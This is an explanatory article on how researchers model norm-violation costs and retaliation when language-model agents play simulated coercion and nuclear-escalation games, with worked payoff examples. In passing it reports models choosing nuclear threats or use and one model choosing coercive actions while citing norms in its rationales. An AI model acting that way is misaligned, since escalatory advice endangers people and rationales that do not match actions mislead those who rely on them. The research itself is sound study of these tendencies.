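# Norm-violation costs and reciprocity in simulations of coercion and escalation by language model agents

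## What coercion, escalation, norms and reciprocity mean in a model

In a simulation of coercion, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the parties to a dispute. One model might act for a state that wants a territory and another for the state that holds it. Over one or more rounds they make offers, threaten, resist and retaliate, and researchers record every move. Coercion means using threats or pressure to make another actor accept what it would otherwise refuse. Escalation means taking more severe actions than those used so far in the dispute.

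Researchers explain the moves with a payoff function, a formula that scores each available action by what the actor gains from it and by whatever else the actor seems to care about. Two of these other concerns matter most when one side is pressuring another. An actor may put some weight on not breaking a law, a promise or a shared rule, apart from any punishment that follows, and this weight is its norm-violation cost. It may also be willing to accept a loss to harm someone who acted with hostility, which economists call negative reciprocity. Both are easiest to understand by comparison with a game that has neither.

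### A game in which pressure pays

In game theory, a game specifies the players, what each can do, and what each gets from every combination of choices. The number assigned to a player's result is called a payoff. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) models the dispute over Greenland as a small game, with the United States as the strong side and Denmark as the weak one. The strong side either offers a partnership or applies pressure, for example through tariff threats or military signalling. The weak side either accepts or resists. Each side chooses without seeing the other's move. In each cell of the payoff table, the strong side's payoff comes first.

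| | Weak side accepts | Weak side resists |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side offers | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Strong side presses | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs measure strategic value, not money. Each side gets 2 from a partnership that both want. If the strong side makes an offer and the weak side resists, the weak side protects its sovereignty and perhaps gets better terms, while the strong side gains nothing from its restraint and loses a point. The strong side does best when its pressure works, but if the weak side resists the pressure, the result is deadlock.

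A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. If the weak side accepts, the strong side gets 3 by pressing and 2 by offering. If the weak side resists, the strong side gets 0 by pressing and −1 by offering. Pressing is the strong side's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The weak side has no dominant strategy, because it does better to resist an offer (3 rather than 2) but to accept under pressure (1 rather than 0). It can work out that the strong side will press, so it accepts. Press and accept, with payoffs of 3 and 1, is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

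The strong side is better off for having pressed, and only the weak side would rather be back at 2 and 2. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each follow their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Adl and Williams conclude that coercion between two parties succeeds unless something outside the pair, such as allies willing to enforce a rule, prevents it. That follows from their numbers, but it depends heavily on the 1 that the weak side gets for giving in. If yielding were worth less to the weak side than deadlock (because a government that yielded would fall, for example), it would resist, the strong side would still press, and both would end with nothing.

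### What the material account leaves out

People often refuse bad deals even when refusing leaves them worse off. The standard demonstration is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first ran as an experiment in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Both know the rules, and they usually play only once so that neither has a reputation to build. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. But proposers typically offer around 40% of the sum, and responders often reject offers below 30%.

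The responder facing a low offer is in much the same position as the weak side under pressure. In the table above, if the weak side resists, it loses one point and the strong side loses three. A weak side that is willing to give up one point to take three from whoever threatened it will resist, so press and accept is no longer an equilibrium.

It is harder to say why responders refuse. When Bolton and Zwick (1995) took away the responder's power to punish, the share of outcomes that matched the purely material prediction rose from 30% to nearly 100%, so refusal seems to depend on whether it hurts the proposer. But responders could want to punish the proposer or only to shrink the gap between the two payoffs, and the result fits both motives because a refusal that leaves the proposer's share intact does neither. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness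 in Language Models*, let the proposer keep its share after a rejection because they found it very hard to write convincing stories in which that share vanished too. Refusal in their version is therefore not retaliation, since the model gives up its own share without reducing the proposer's.

People also hold back from acts that would benefit them. In the dictator game the receiver cannot refuse, so a proposer who cared only about money would keep everything. Yet people routinely give away significantly more than nothing, as Chan and colleagues note, citing John List's 2009 review of the experiments. The usual example outside the laboratory is the norm against using nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have fought, and sometimes lost, wars against states without nuclear weapons and still not used them. Fear of the consequences would produce the same restraint, so it is often hard to tell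 whether the norm or the fear is responsible.

A payoff function can account for norms and reciprocity with two added terms. One is a penalty, weighted by δ, for an action that breaks a norm. The other is a reciprocity term, weighted by β, which can give a player a positive payoff for harming a hostile opponent. In each column of the table, the strong side gets exactly one point more from pressing than from offering, so a norm-violation penalty of more than one point makes it prefer to offer.

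### Deterrence, compellence and escalation

"Apply pressure" can mean either of two kinds of coercion, deterrence or compellence, which the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make an adversary do something. Schelling illustrates the difference with two cars. If I park in front of you to block your way, you decide whether to collide. If you want me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash.

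Who has to act first affects a threat's timing, clarity and assurances. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can keep putting off compliance. "Do nothing" is also a clearer instruction than "go back", which leaves open how far. In both cases, the target needs an assurance that compliance will end the matter. When a deterrent threat works, each day without incident confirms that assurance. With a compellent threat, it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that no further demands will follow.

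Compellence can also work slowly. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and France had said it would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. Schelling argues that cutting off supplies put pressure on France without quite giving it an occasion to fight.

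The strong side's pressure in the two-by-two game is compellence without a deadline, an exact demand or an assurance. Accepting is worth 1 and ends the game. In a simulation with several rounds, an agent that gives way may face a second demand. An agent that resists the first demand could therefore be retaliating or anticipating further demands, and its choice alone doesn't show which.

Most escalation designs go back to the strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 described conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs with recognisable thresholds. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reduced the ladder to 30 options, from total surrender to thermonuclear launch, for a nuclear crisis game between three models. The models saw verbal descriptions of the rungs without their numbers, so they had to judge severity from the wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026)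 uses five options in three tiers: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Adl and Williams give their agents eight actions and count four as escalatory, namely military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance.

These choices make the main results hard to compare. An angry speech raises the escalation rate (the share of choices that fall in the escalatory class) in Adl and Williams's simulation, while a conventional attack does not affect the main measure used by Jensen and colleagues, which counts only nuclear threats and nuclear use. The escalation rate also differs from escalation in the ordinary sense. A state that imposes the same sanctions five rounds in a row has a rate of 100%, even though its actions have not become more severe since the first round.

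### What a language model agent is

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent in a simulation when a program gives it a role prompt that specifies which actor it plays and what that actor wants, a history of the dispute so far, and a list of actions to choose from. The model replies with a choice, often with a short rationale. The program adds the choice to the history and sends the next prompt.

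*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a nearly minimal escalation game. Two fictional nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium. Each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 9 publicly arms nuclear weapons and 10 launches them, eliminating the opponent. Only Alpha has the weapons. The experimenters scripted nine rounds of rising tension, and the model, as Alpha's strategic adviser, decides only the tenth. Because the history is fixed and only the language of the prompt varies, any systematic difference in the answers has to come from the language. The game also gets answers from several models that refuse to reply when asked directly whether to launch.

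When the history is fixed, the agent's actions have no consequences. Payne instead has models play each other. Both sides move at once. Each announces an intention, then privately chooses an action that need not match it, and each remembers what the other did. This allows bluffing, betrayal and revenge. It also means no two games share a history, so a difference between two models may come partly from the opponents and events each happened to face.

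Neither design builds in the payoff function that researchers later use to explain the choices. They infer the weights from behaviour, much as an economist infers a shopper's tastes from purchases. A large weight on retaliation describes a pattern in what the model chose after hostile moves and doesn't imply that the model was angry. The pattern may also be inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models each prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

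### Why people build these simulations

One reason is that models may end up advising governments. Jensen and colleagues, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. Military analysts share this worry. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in a wargame between two nuclear-armed nations with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

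An official deciding whether to buy a language model adviser needs evidence that a tendency belongs to the model and persists through changes that shouldn't matter, such as a rerun or a reshuffled list of options. The evidence should also show how the advice changes with the state receiving it and with the wording of the threat. Across the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and seven of the eight models chose those options most often when the acting state was North Korea. The official can use these results without knowing what a human adviser would have said, because the benchmark has no correct answers and a human adviser's answer would not supply one.

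Other researchers expect models to bargain with one another on behalf of people and firms. Chan and colleagues gave this as their reason for testing cooperation in 2023. In Anthropic's later *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, with no human intervention once trading began. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The stronger of two models got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. Because this was a friendly market among colleagues, it is weak evidence about what happens when an agent is threatened.

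*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she wastes her money and Bob is worse off. The paper's remedy is to make the agent take a threat to burn $100 exactly as seriously as a threat to spend it on the advertisements. Alice keeps her leverage, but Bob loses nothing if she burns the money. Most shopkeepers would ignore a rival's threat to burn her own money, so the agent has to behave quite unlike a person. A test has to establish how the particular agent, with its particular instructions, responds to the threats it will face.

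Of these uses, only standing in for human players requires models to behave as people do. Models are cheaper and easier to get than generals and ministers, and they don't get tired, but researchers still need evidence that they behave like people. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes testing whether models reproduce human effects that have held up in follow-up work, one effect at a time and under matching experimental conditions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) shows why a general impression of likeness is not enough. In one comparison covering 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Hullman and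 colleagues would use simulated participants to explore ideas and improve a study's design, but to confirm a claim about people, they want human data as well, with a statistical correction for the models' errors.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, is more sceptical still, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decision-making in a wargame would not capture how strange people are. Whether or not Cohen is right, the same result can be good evidence for one use and poor evidence for another. In Payne's 21 games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. This finding needs no human comparison if it is only about the three models in that game, but it does if it is used to claim what threats do between governments. Payne makes calibration against known patterns of human reasoning a condition of using such simulations for strategic analysis.

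## How to write the cost of breaking a norm

A norm cost should represent an actor's respect for a rule, not its fear of the consequences of breaking it. Modellers can write that cost in at least four ways, which sometimes give different results for the same threat.

Suppose a state wants a port its neighbour holds. It can make an ordinary offer, with a payoff of 0, or threaten tariffs, with a payoff of 3. The material weight α is 1, we leave out every other term, and we assume for now that nobody retaliates. Without a norm cost, the state makes the threat. How large does δ have to be before it makes the offer instead?

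### A fixed penalty

The simplest version subtracts the same amount for any action that breaks the norm:

u(a) = α·x(a) − δ·v(a)

Here x(a) is the actor's payoff from action a, and v(a) is 1 if the action breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. The threat is worth 3 − δ and the offer is worth 0, so the state prefers the offer once δ exceeds 3. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so if α were 2, δ would have to exceed 6. Adl and Williams write the norm cost this way in their Greenland simulation.

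A flag is easy to code, but it gives every violation the same cost. Suppose δ is 2 and the state could also threaten invasion, which would bring 3.5. The offer is still worth 0 and the tariff threat 1, while the invasion threat is worth 1.5. The state threatens invasion because the more severe violation carries no extra cost. This is a serious defect in a model of escalation, because much of the purpose of such a model is to study how far an actor goes after its first violation.

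*Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) also uses a penalty that ignores the size of the violation, so it predicts that a player in the dictator game either splits the money equally or keeps all of it. In experiments, 35–40% of dictators keep everything, but many others give something between nothing and half. López-Pérez acknowledges the mismatch and notes that it disappears if the penalty depends on which violation the player commits.

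### A graded penalty

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, replace the flag with a rating of how appropriate each action is. With δ for their norm weight, the payoff is

u(a) = α·x(a) + δ·N(a)

where N(a) runs from −1, if everyone considers the action very inappropriate, to 1, if everyone considers it very appropriate. Suppose raters put the tariff threat at −0.8 and the offer at 0.9. The threat is then worth 3 − 0.8δ and the offer 0.9δ, so the state makes the offer once δ exceeds about 1.76.

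A third option might be a vaguely worded warning that would also bring 3 and that raters put at −0.1. With δ at 2, the explicit threat is worth 1.4, the offer 1.8 and the warning 2.8, so the state issues the warning. With a flag, the modeller would have to decide in advance whether the warning counts as a violation. The two versions also put δ on different scales. In the graded version, an actor with a δ of 2 would give up 4 to move from the worst-rated action to the best, so a δ from one simulation means little in another that uses a different form.

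To get the ratings, Krupka and Weber described a dictator game to 199 people and asked them to rate every available action on a four-point scale, scored −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. At the end they drew one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. This makes the task a coordination game, in which players do well by choosing what others choose, so the raters' best guide is what they think everybody recognises as the norm rather than their own opinions. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral category because raters could have coordinated on it without thinking about the norm.

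Krupka and Weber then tested whether the ratings predict behaviour, using two games with the same possible final payoffs. In one, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In the other, both players start with $5 and the dictator can give or take. An outcome of $8 for the dictator and $2 for the other player was rated −0.44 when the dictator gave $2, but −0.67 when the dictator took $3. They used such differences to predict that more dictators in the taking game would split the money equally and that, among those who kept more than half, more would keep everything.

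The choices of a separate group of 106 dictators matched both predictions. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% split equally in the giving game and 37% in the taking game. Among those who kept more than half, 40% left the other person nothing in the giving game and 52% in the taking game. The result is less certain than it looks, because several other experiments failed to find that the taking game makes people more generous (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*). However, the paper reports general agreement that the wording of the instructions can change how much people give.

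Krupka and Weber also estimated what compliance is worth in money. Their players in the dictator role would give up $5.66 to take a very appropriate action rather than a very inappropriate one. The same calculation gave $5.68 and $2.67 for two earlier experiments. The method can be applied to states or language models, but there is no reason to expect the same dollar figure.

Another of their findings is that how the dictator reaches an outcome matters as well as the outcome itself. Keeping all $10 in the game scored −0.80, but keeping it by declining to play, so that the other person never learned of the game, scored only −0.07. A modeller should therefore collect separate ratings for getting the port through an open threat and for getting it by quietly holding back investment, even if the payoffs are equal.

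### A penalty that depends on the others

Many actors keep a rule only while others keep it. In López-Pérez's model, a player who complies bears no cost, and a player who breaks the norm gets

u(a) = x(a) − δ·r

where r is the number of players who have respected it. If the neighbour has kept the norm, r is 1 and the state holds back when δ exceeds 3. If the neighbour has broken it, r is 0 and no δ, however large, stops the threat. In a simulation with five other players who have all complied, a δ of just over 0.6 is enough. Adding players to the simulation therefore raises the cost of a violation although nobody's values have changed. A modeller who doesn't want that can use the share of players who complied instead of the number.

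When both sides move at once, each has to act on what it expects the other to do. If δ is 5 and the neighbour complies with probability p, the expected penalty is 5p, so the state holds back only if p is above 0.6. Two states that would both rather comply can still threaten each other because neither trusts the other. López-Pérez proves a version of this for two firms choosing how much to produce. It is an equilibrium for both firms to break the norm, even when both have internalised it and each knows that the other has.

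According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people's preference for following a rule depends on empirical expectations about what others do and normative expectations about what others think one ought to do (*Norms in the Wild*, a review of her book of that name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* summarises her view as being that behaviour comes to match normative beliefs only when people have this conditional preference and also believe that others will conform.

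A simple way to code this is to multiply δ by two switches, one for each expectation, set to 1 if the state holds that expectation and 0 if it doesn't. With δ at 4, the state holds back if it expects its peers to refrain from threats and to condemn a threat. If it lacks either expectation, the penalty is zero and it makes the threat. The program has to ask each agent what it expects before it moves, because a researcher can't tell from the action alone whether a switch was off or δ was low.

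### An absolute prohibition

An absolute norm against threats removes them from the state's options, whether a threat would have a payoff of 3 or 300. The state chooses the best remaining action.

A peremptory norm of international law, or *jus cogens*, is a natural candidate for this treatment because states cannot set it aside by treaty. Some lawyers count self-determination among these norms, and Adl and Williams infer that no material gain could make a forced acquisition of Greenland legally acceptable. That inference concerns what the law permits, but a payoff function describes what an actor does, and states do break rules that allow no exceptions. Their payoff function gives δ a finite value, so a large enough gain would outweigh it. Forced acquisition is also not among the eight actions available to their agents, so the simulation could not test whether the agents would rule it out.

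Absolute prohibitions are also hard to apply when it is uncertain whether an action breaks the norm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tariff threat counts as unlawful coercion. With a fixed δ of 20, the expected penalty is 2, and the state goes ahead. Under a prohibition, ruling out every action that carries any risk of a violation would leave almost none, so the modeller has to choose a cut-off that the norm doesn't supply. Absolute prohibitions are better suited to modelling a hard limit written into an agent's instructions than to modelling a government.

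The four versions treat the same threat as follows.

| Norm cost | Value of the threat | The state makes the offer instead when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3 − δ | δ is above 3 |
| Graded (threat −0.8, offer 0.9) | 3 − 0.8δ, against 0.9δ for the offer | δ is above about 1.76 |
| Conditional, two players | 3 − δ if the neighbour has complied, otherwise 3 | δ is above 3 and the neighbour has complied |
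| Absolute | Not available | Always |

### Keeping punishment out of δ

An actor that breaks a norm may dislike doing so because it feels bound by the norm. It may also lose standing with others, and they may punish it. Only the first of these, the inner cost, belongs in δ. Reputation can have its own term, as in a model by Bénabou and Tirole that Capraro and colleagues review, where the reputational payoff is multiplied by the probability that others see the action. An actor that breaks a norm in secret then loses no reputation but still bears the inner cost. If the other players can retaliate, punishment needs no separate term because it already lowers the actor's material payoff.

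Including retaliation in δ is a mistake because it counts the punishment twice. Suppose a threat brings a state 3, the state's inner cost is 1, and the neighbour's retaliation will take away 1.5. The threat is worth 0.5, so the state makes it. A modeller who thinks of δ as "everything bad that follows from breaking the rule" would set it at 2.5. The simulated neighbour's retaliation would then take away another 1.5, making the threat worth −1, and the state would hold back only because of the double counting.

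Adl and Williams risk counting reputational costs twice, the same problem that arises with retaliation. Their list of parameters defines δ as norm internalisation, but elsewhere they describe the cost as reputational, with possible condemnation by the United Nations and diplomatic backlash. Their simulation also has agents playing Denmark, NATO and Canada, who can produce some of that backlash. If third parties in the game can respond to a violation, a separate reputation term should cover only losses outside the game.

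The same error can occur in reverse when researchers infer δ from choices. If the payoff entries contain only the immediate effect of each action, an agent that holds back because it fears the consequences in the next round looks like one that respects the norm. In the example, its estimated δ could be near 2.5 when its inner cost is 1.

One remedy is to offer the same choice first in private with no possible reply, then with observers, then with an opponent who can retaliate. In Krupka and Weber's dictator game, participants divided $10 anonymously between two envelopes and still gave away $2.46 on average, which fear of punishment can hardly explain. With a language model, though, only the prompt establishes that the choice is private, and the model may not act as if that were true. The last round of a game whose length everyone knows is a useful second check.

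Measuring respect for rules outside the dispute also helps. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) had people walk a figure across a screen past five traffic lights, losing money for every second they waited at red. Waiting time predicted how much people gave in the dictator game. It also correlated with the lowest offer they would accept in the ultimatum game, so some refusals that look like retaliation may come from following a rule about which offers to refuse.

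### Whose norm it is, and who rates it

The modeller has to say which population holds a norm. Diplomats in general may accept a rule against threatening allies, while the government making the threat gives it little support. An actor can also hold a conviction that its society doesn't share. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan who knows that most people approve of a $5 steak but buys a $10 vegan meal anyway. They review a model by Bašić and Verrina (2021) that gives separate weights to the social norm and the personal norm. For a state, the social norm could be what other governments accept, and the personal norm could be what its own leaders believe. The second weight is worth adding only if the personal norm has its own ratings.

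Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a follow-up to Krupka and Weber, collected ratings from 38 outsiders and from 76 people who had just played the dictator game, and found no significant differences between dictators, recipients and outsiders. Paying people to predict what others will answer probably helps prevent them from rating their own conduct generously. When Rustichini and Villeval instead asked people for their own view of what was fair, those who had acted against their first answer shifted their later answers to fit what they had done.

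This is reassuring about the method, but everyone in Erkut and colleagues' experiment was a student in Maastricht judging how to divide €10. The parties to a sovereignty dispute may disagree about what the rule is, so it is safer to collect ratings from people on each side and give each actor its own population's ratings, at least where the ratings differ.

The average can also hide a split within one group. In Krupka and Weber's data, 43% of raters called giving away all $10 very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate, but the mean rating is 0.18, which looks like mild approval. A tariff threat with a mean near zero could be one that raters are indifferent to or one they strongly disagree about, so the modeller has to look at the whole distribution.

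Raters should see exactly the words the agents see. Capraro and colleagues describe an ultimatum game in which people refused more often when the option was worded "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was worded "reducing the proposer's payoff", although both had the same effect. Raters may likewise rate the same action differently if it is called "economic pressure" rather than "tariff adjustment".

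In many disputes, each side thinks the other broke the norm first, and a conditional penalty can then fail to deter either of them. Let q be the probability an actor assigns to the other side having started it. The actor's expected penalty is (1 − q)·δ. If δ is 5, the actor holds back from the threat only if q is below 0.4. If both sides put q at 0.7, each expects a penalty of 1.5 and both make the threat, even though both accept the rule.

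A single flag set by the modeller can't represent this, so the program needs one record of what happened and another of what each side believes happened. Under López-Pérez's norm, a player who is unsure should assume that earlier movers complied. This is a workable default, though a generous one for rivals. The modeller can also state in the scenario which side broke the rule first, then swap the sides across runs to see whether an agent's restraint depends on who broke it first.

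### Language models as raters

Models are much cheaper raters than people, but using their ratings changes what δ measures. δ measures how closely an agent's choices follow human norms when the payoff function uses human ratings, and how closely they follow the agent's own assessment when it uses the agent's ratings. A low δ on human ratings could mean that the model gives the norm little weight or that it ranks the actions differently than people do, and telling these apart requires the model's own ratings.

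Researchers have to check whether a model rates actions as people do for each model and set of actions they use. They can follow Krupka and Weber by asking the model to predict the most common human answer, over repeated runs and with the actions in random order. For the same dictator game, the mean ratings of Krupka and Weber's American raters and Erkut and colleagues' outsiders differ by at most 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, which gives a rough idea of what counts as close agreement. But both sets of ratings have been public for years, so a model that matches them may have learned them in training. A harder test is to collect people's ratings of the simulation's own threats and offers and compare the model's ratings with those.

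Even a perfect rater may not act on its ratings. Adl and Williams describe a game in which Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, chose coercive actions while citing norms and institutions in its rationales. This is only one illustrative game, but it shows that a model can write fluently about a norm without having a high δ.

### Signs of a bad specification

If a flag never varies with the situation, δ could simply measure a dislike of certain actions. In Adl and Williams's formula, the flag depends only on the action chosen. A military display therefore gets the same flag whether the United States uses it to gain territory or Denmark uses it to defend its own, which few accounts of the norm would accept. The flag should change with the actor, the target and what came before. A good test is to compare two scenarios with the same payoffs, where the action breaks the rule in only one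 of them.

A negative δ means that the actor gains from breaking the norm. Krupka and Weber assume the weight is never below zero and remark that a negative one might describe antisocial people who enjoy violations. Adl and Williams report negative values for two of their eight models. A negative estimate can also result from wrong payoffs, so the payoffs are worth checking before concluding that a model likes breaking rules. Suppose the modeller enters 3 for the threat, but the agent, told to be a tough negotiator, treats it as worth 5 and has a true δ of 1. The agent then acts as if the threat were worth 5 − 1 = 4, and solving 3 − δ = 4 gives an estimated δ of −1.

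The agents may also never have been told about the norm. If a scenario involves fictional states and an invented treaty that the prompt doesn't mention, a δ near zero reflects ignorance of the treaty. A model has probably seen a real rule, such as the UN Charter's ban on threats of force, in training, but it may not connect that rule with the choice it faces. Asking a separate copy of the model which actions would break a rule, without asking it to choose one, shows whether it recognises the violation. Running the game with and without a plain statement of the rule shows whether the reminder changes what the agents do.

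## How to write negative reciprocity

A norm cost can hold an actor back from making a threat, while negative reciprocity affects how the target responds. To write negative reciprocity as a term in a payoff function, the modeller has to decide whether an unequal outcome or the other side's wish to do harm provokes the target.

Dislike of inequality and a desire to punish hostile intentions would each explain a refusal in the ultimatum game, but they can lead to different choices in a simulated dispute. A state that dislikes inequality resists any settlement that leaves it far behind, even one drafted by a neutral mediator. A state that punishes hostile intentions may accept those terms from the mediator but refuse them from a rival that threatened it.

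A state that retaliates today to deter threats next year is acting out of ordinary self-interest, so this motive belongs in the material payoff. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) use "reciprocity" only for responses that don't depend on a future reward.

### Punishing an unequal outcome

The best-known model of the first motive comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. For two players, the payoff is

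u = x_own − e·max(x_other − x_own, 0) − g·max(x_own − x_other, 0)

The envy weight, e, applies when the player is behind, and the guilt weight, g, applies when the player is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt write these weights as α and β, but they are not the material and reciprocity weights. With more than two players, each player averages the gaps between itself and the others.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that the guilt weight is between 0 and 1 and never exceeds the envy weight. A player with a guilt weight of 0.5 doesn't mind whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to someone who has less. At 1, it would throw a dollar away just to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. The envy weight has no upper limit. A player with an envy weight of 4 would pay $1 to make someone who is ahead lose $1.25.

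In the ultimatum game, a responder with envy weight e gets s − e(1 − 2s) from accepting a share s of the money and 0 from refusing, so the smallest share it accepts is e/(1 + 2e). When e is 1, that share is one third. Out of $10, the responder refuses $3, which is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to it, and accepts $4, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2. The smallest acceptable share stays below half however strong the envy is. To match the experiments, Fehr and Schmidt suppose that 30% of people have an envy weight of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1, and 10% have 4, which leads them to refuse anything below 44%.

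The same calculation applies to the two-by-two coercion game. If the weak side accepts under pressure, it gets 1 and the strong side gets 3, so accepting is worth 1 − 2e to the weak side. Resisting leaves both with nothing, so the weak side resists when its envy weight e exceeds 0.5.

A refusal makes sense in this model only if it closes the gap in payoffs. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere ran an experiment in which several responders competed to accept one proposer's offer. By the fifth and final round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. As Fehr and Schmidt explain, a responder who expects somebody else to accept cannot prevent the inequality by refusing. Likewise, if a large state can get a naval base from any of several neighbours, each may give way even though it would have resisted if it were the only option. A modeller who saw only the neighbours' choices could wrongly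 conclude that they had no envy.

Equality is also harder to define between states. Fehr and Schmidt take an equal split as the standard because participants enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles at random. A superpower and a small ally don't start as equals, so the modeller has to decide whether the ally compares total wealth, gains from the settlement or something else. Adl and Williams compare the payoff changes that an action causes and give gaps in both directions the same weight, γ. Their actors therefore dislike being ahead as much as being behind, whereas Fehr and Schmidt expect most people to mind being behind more.

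### The same offer with different alternatives

Responders consider what else the proposer could have offered, as well as the outcome. In the small ultimatum games in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), the proposer chose between 8/2, meaning 8 for itself and 2 for the responder, and one alternative. When the alternative was 5/5, 44% of responders refused 8/2, compared with 27% when it was 2/8.

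Envy cannot explain the difference, because the responder in both games can either accept 2 while the proposer gets 8 or refuse and leave both with nothing. Anyone with an envy weight above one third should therefore refuse in both. The proposer's intention differs, because choosing this offer over an equal split means taking more, while choosing it over keeping 2 and giving 8 only avoids ending up far behind.

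Falk and Fischbacher found the same pattern when they asked 111 people in Zurich to rate the kindness of various divisions of 10 Swiss francs on a scale from −100 to +100. Ratings of the 8/2 division depended heavily on the alternatives.

| What else the proposer could have offered | Average rating of 8/2 |
|---|---|
| Any split in whole francs | −71.9 |
| Only 2/8 | −47.7 |
| Nothing else | −31.5 |
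| Only splits that were worse for the responder | −9.1 |

These ratings reflect feelings about imaginary offers, and nobody had to pay to punish anyone. Still, a proposer with no choice got a rating of −31.5, so the outcome seems to matter even when it reveals nothing about intentions. Blount's 1995 experiment supports this, since some responders refused very unequal offers even when a random device made them, although they accepted lower amounts from the device than from a person.

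Fehr and Schmidt accept that Blount's result shows the envy weight changing between random and deliberate offers. They argue that people usually infer bad intentions from unequal outcomes, so the envy weight can stand in for a reaction to intentions as long as every offer is deliberate. The 2003 experiment is a problem for this argument, because a person chose the offer in both games and the refusal rate still changed.

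Studies disagree about whether people react to intentions. Fehr and Schmidt cite two 1997 studies by Bolton and co-authors that found no sign of such a reaction. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) later found that both rewards and punishments were substantially weaker when the design ruled out attributing intentions to the other player. On balance, a model of retaliation needs both motives, but a modeller who has room for only one should probably choose intentions if the simulation is about threats.

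### Kindness and beliefs about beliefs

To put intentions into a payoff function, Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, measures an action against what the player could have done instead:

kindness = (what the action gives you − your equitable payoff) / (the most it could have given you − the least)

Your equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least that the other player could have given you, ignoring options that hurt one player without helping the other. If the strong side expects the weak side to accept, it can give the weak side 2 by offering a partnership or 1 by pressing. The weak side's equitable payoff is therefore 1.5, so offering has a kindness of 0.5 and pressing −0.5.

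A player's payoff is then

u = x_own + β·k_other·(1 + k_own)

where k_other is how kind the player believes the other is being, and k_own is how kind the player is being in return. If both are negative, their product is positive, so being unkind to an unkind opponent pays. The 1 has no effect on choices. Rabin includes it so that someone who has suffered an injury is still worse off after taking revenge. Rabin's own formula has no β and varies the size of the material payoffs instead, which has the same effect.

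When pressured, the weak side can accept, which gives the strong side 3, or resist, which gives it 0. Resisting leaves both sides worse off than accepting, so it doesn't count towards the equitable payoff, which is therefore 3. Accepting has a kindness of 0 and resisting has a kindness of −1. For the weak side, accepting is worth 1 − 0.5β and resisting is worth 0, so it resists once β exceeds 2.

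To judge whether another player is being kind, a player needs a belief about what the other player believes. In Rabin's example, a couple want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the opera and she prefers boxing. If she goes to the boxing expecting him to be there, she is doing what suits them both, but if she expects him to be at the opera, she is spoiling the evening for both of them. Because she goes to the boxing in either case, he has to judge what she expected him to do to know whether to feel wronged.

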